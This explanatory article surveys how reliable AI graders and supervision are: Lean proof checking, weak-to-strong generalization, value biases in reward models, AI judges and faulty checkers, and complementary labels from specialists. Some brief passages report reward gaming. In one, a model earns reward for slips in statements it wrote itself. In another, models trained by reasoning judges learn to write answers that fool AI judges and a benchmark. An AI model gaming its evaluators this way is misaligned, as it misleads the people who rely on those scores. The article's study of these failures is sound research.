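Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Writing a proof this way is laborious, but Shao and colleagues say its correctness is then guaranteed. AI systems now do much of this work. One of them, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad with formal proofs.

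Lean rejects a proof step that doesn't follow, even if every expert finds it convincing. A model rewarded by Lean therefore can't get more reward by exploiting such mistakes or by writing confidently or elegantly, so training gives it no incentive to learn what persuades a reader.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The twin prime conjecture says that for every number N there are two primes larger than N that differ by 2. If someone writes "for some N" instead of "for every N", the primes 3 and 5 are enough to prove the statement, and Lean will accept the proof.

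Other slips are harder to see. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and it normally defines division by zero as 0 too. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them and the theorem is worthless. A model that writes both the statement and the proof would earn rewards for such slips, so someone else should write the statement or at least check it.

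Checking the statement usually takes much less reading than checking the proof, since a statement of a few lines may need a long proof. But the definitions behind the statement can be long, and experts have to judge whether they capture the intended idea. Mathematicians who share a wrong impression of what a definition covers would all approve it. One safeguard is to prove simple facts that should follow from the definition, such as that 7 is prime and 1 is not. Like planted errors, these facts test only what somebody thought of.

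Lean also returns the same result for a valid proof of a landmark theorem as for a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. A theorem's importance depends on what it explains and what other mathematicians can do with it, which may take years to become clear. A developer who wants an AI system to find important theorems still needs people to judge importance.

### When a model surpasses flawed labels

Most subjects have nothing like Lean, and graders have to learn from labels that are sometimes wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied at OpenAI what happens when a capable model learns from a less capable labeler. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They then compared the larger model with a copy trained on correct labels:

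share of gap recovered = (student − labeler) / (student trained on correct labels − labeler)

In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled 56.6% of images correctly. A newer model got 64.2% right when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so training on AlexNet's labels closed 42% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the equivalent gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Training on a weaker model's labels worked worst for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to an evaluator's job.

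The students also copied their labelers' mistakes. A student's rate of agreement with its labeler was often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy, which could happen only if the student repeated some of the labeler's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, which suggests that the students learned the task first and the labeler's mistakes later. Burns and colleagues could find that moment only by looking at the correct answers.

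Burns and colleagues used artificial labels to test whether student models copy predictable errors more than random ones. Some sets of labels had random mistakes, while others had mistakes that the student had all the information it needed to reproduce. Students surpassed their labels by more when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

Suppose mathematicians miss a recognisable kind of flaw 30% of the time. Then 70% of their marks on proofs with that flaw are right, and a grader that has seen enough of these marks scores best by always reporting the flaw, which makes it more accurate than the mathematicians. But if they miss the flaw 80% of the time, the grader scores best by never reporting it, so it misses the flaw every time. The exception is a flaw that the grader can't tell apart from others that mathematicians usually catch. The grader will tend to report all of these flaws, and will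 be right.

Larger students copied fewer of their labelers' errors, but Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this with human labelers. A large model has had no particular reason to learn to predict small models' mistakes, but it has trained on so much human writing that it may be very good at predicting human ones. Rewarding confident answers during training, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the recovered share on language tasks to nearly 80%, though this helps only when the student's confident answers are right.

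Pretraining can also add biases that the labels don't contain. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, the graders that developers use to train chatbots. They used questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and looked at which words each model scored highest. Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between models trained on identical preference data. Neither answer is wrong, but even a developer who chose the human labels carefully would have got a value judgment that came from pretraining.

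A grader's biases affect the models trained with it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical questions with each of five AI judges, keeping the rubrics the same. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. With one judge, the share of answers that reached the 4,000-character limit rose from 4% to 97%. With another, a length penalty kept answers short without reducing their quality.

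Averaging two judges' scores gave 0.307, worse than the better judge alone. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. Leaving out these answers can't remove mistakes that both judges make, and a stronger judge may not solve the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained by judges that reason before scoring did well by learning to write answers that fool AI judges, including those used in a popular benchmark.

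### When the check is wrong

Automatic checks can also be wrong. When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, the program that compared answers with the key rejected some correct ones because of their formatting. A judge could then have picked the "right" answer in a pair by its layout. The researchers had a second AI model check each answer regardless of format, and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program. They inspected the disagreements by hand and confirmed that formatting was the cause.

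Mistakes like this do more damage as models improve. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from models of different ability.

| Answers that are correct | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
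| 99% | 10 | about 50 | 83% |

A judge trained on the verdicts for the weakest model would mostly learn to recognise wrong answers, while one trained on the verdicts for the strongest would mostly learn the checker's quirks. The same can happen with code if the automatic tests require a detail that wasn't in the task description. An unchanged checker that was good enough for last year's models may therefore be a poor source of training labels for this year's.

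Rerunning a checker doesn't remove these errors, but they are usually easier to fix than errors that experts share. A programmer can read the test that wrongly rejected an answer, find the mistake, and correct it for every future case.

A test's labels can also be correct but easy to guess without judging correctness. Cao and colleagues found that clear differences in style made the labels highly predictable in the pairs they used from RM-Bench, another collection of right and wrong answers. Changing only how the judges weighted attributes brought several of them to almost perfect agreement with the labels. Without RM-Bench, the average gain from new weights fell from 5.5 points to 4.0.

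For the highest-scoring judges on JudgeBench, errors in the answer key would be hard to distinguish from errors by the judge. A score of 96.4% on 350 pairs leaves only about a dozen misses, and a few wrong labels could account for a good part of them. To find out, people at least as careful as the judge would have to read those pairs.

### Asking specialists only what is wrong

Some questions have no automatic check and are too broad for any one expert. A patient's symptoms might come from a disease of the heart, lungs, nerves or blood, and no specialist knows all four fields well. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose picking one of the possible answers to each question at random and asking a specialist in the relevant field whether it is right. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, while a "no" gives a *complementary label*,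 which only rules out that answer.

Complementary labels are enough to estimate how often an AI model is right. With K possible answers, a model that is wrong has picked one of K − 1 wrong ones, and the specialist has ruled out one of those at random. The model's errors therefore coincide with the ruled-out answer once in every K − 1 times, which gives

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of cases where the model picks the ruled-out answer

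If there are four possible answers and the model picks the ruled-out one in 10% of cases, we can calculate, without knowing the right answer to any case, that its error rate is 30% and its accuracy is 70%.

To match the precision of n ordinary labels, the organisers need n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy) complementary ones, which is about 3.9 times as many in this example and about 12.4 times as many with ten possible answers. Yin and colleagues report that complementary labels worked for evaluating language models on medical and financial questions, and for guiding an automatic search for better AI agents.

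The question must be chosen at random. If specialists instead volunteered whichever answer they found easiest to rule out, the model would seldom have picked that answer either. If only a tenth of the model's errors fell on the ruled-out answer, rather than a third, the formula would put its accuracy at 91% instead of 70%.

Specialists can also be wrong about their own field. If they fail to recognise 6% of the cases that belong to it, about 2% of the "no" labels rule out the true answer. A model that gives the true answer in those cases is marked wrong, and its estimated accuracy falls from 70% to about 66%. As with other labels, random misses should hardly change how models rank, but if all cardiologists reject the same unusual form of heart disease, a model that recognises it loses points relative to one that doesn't.
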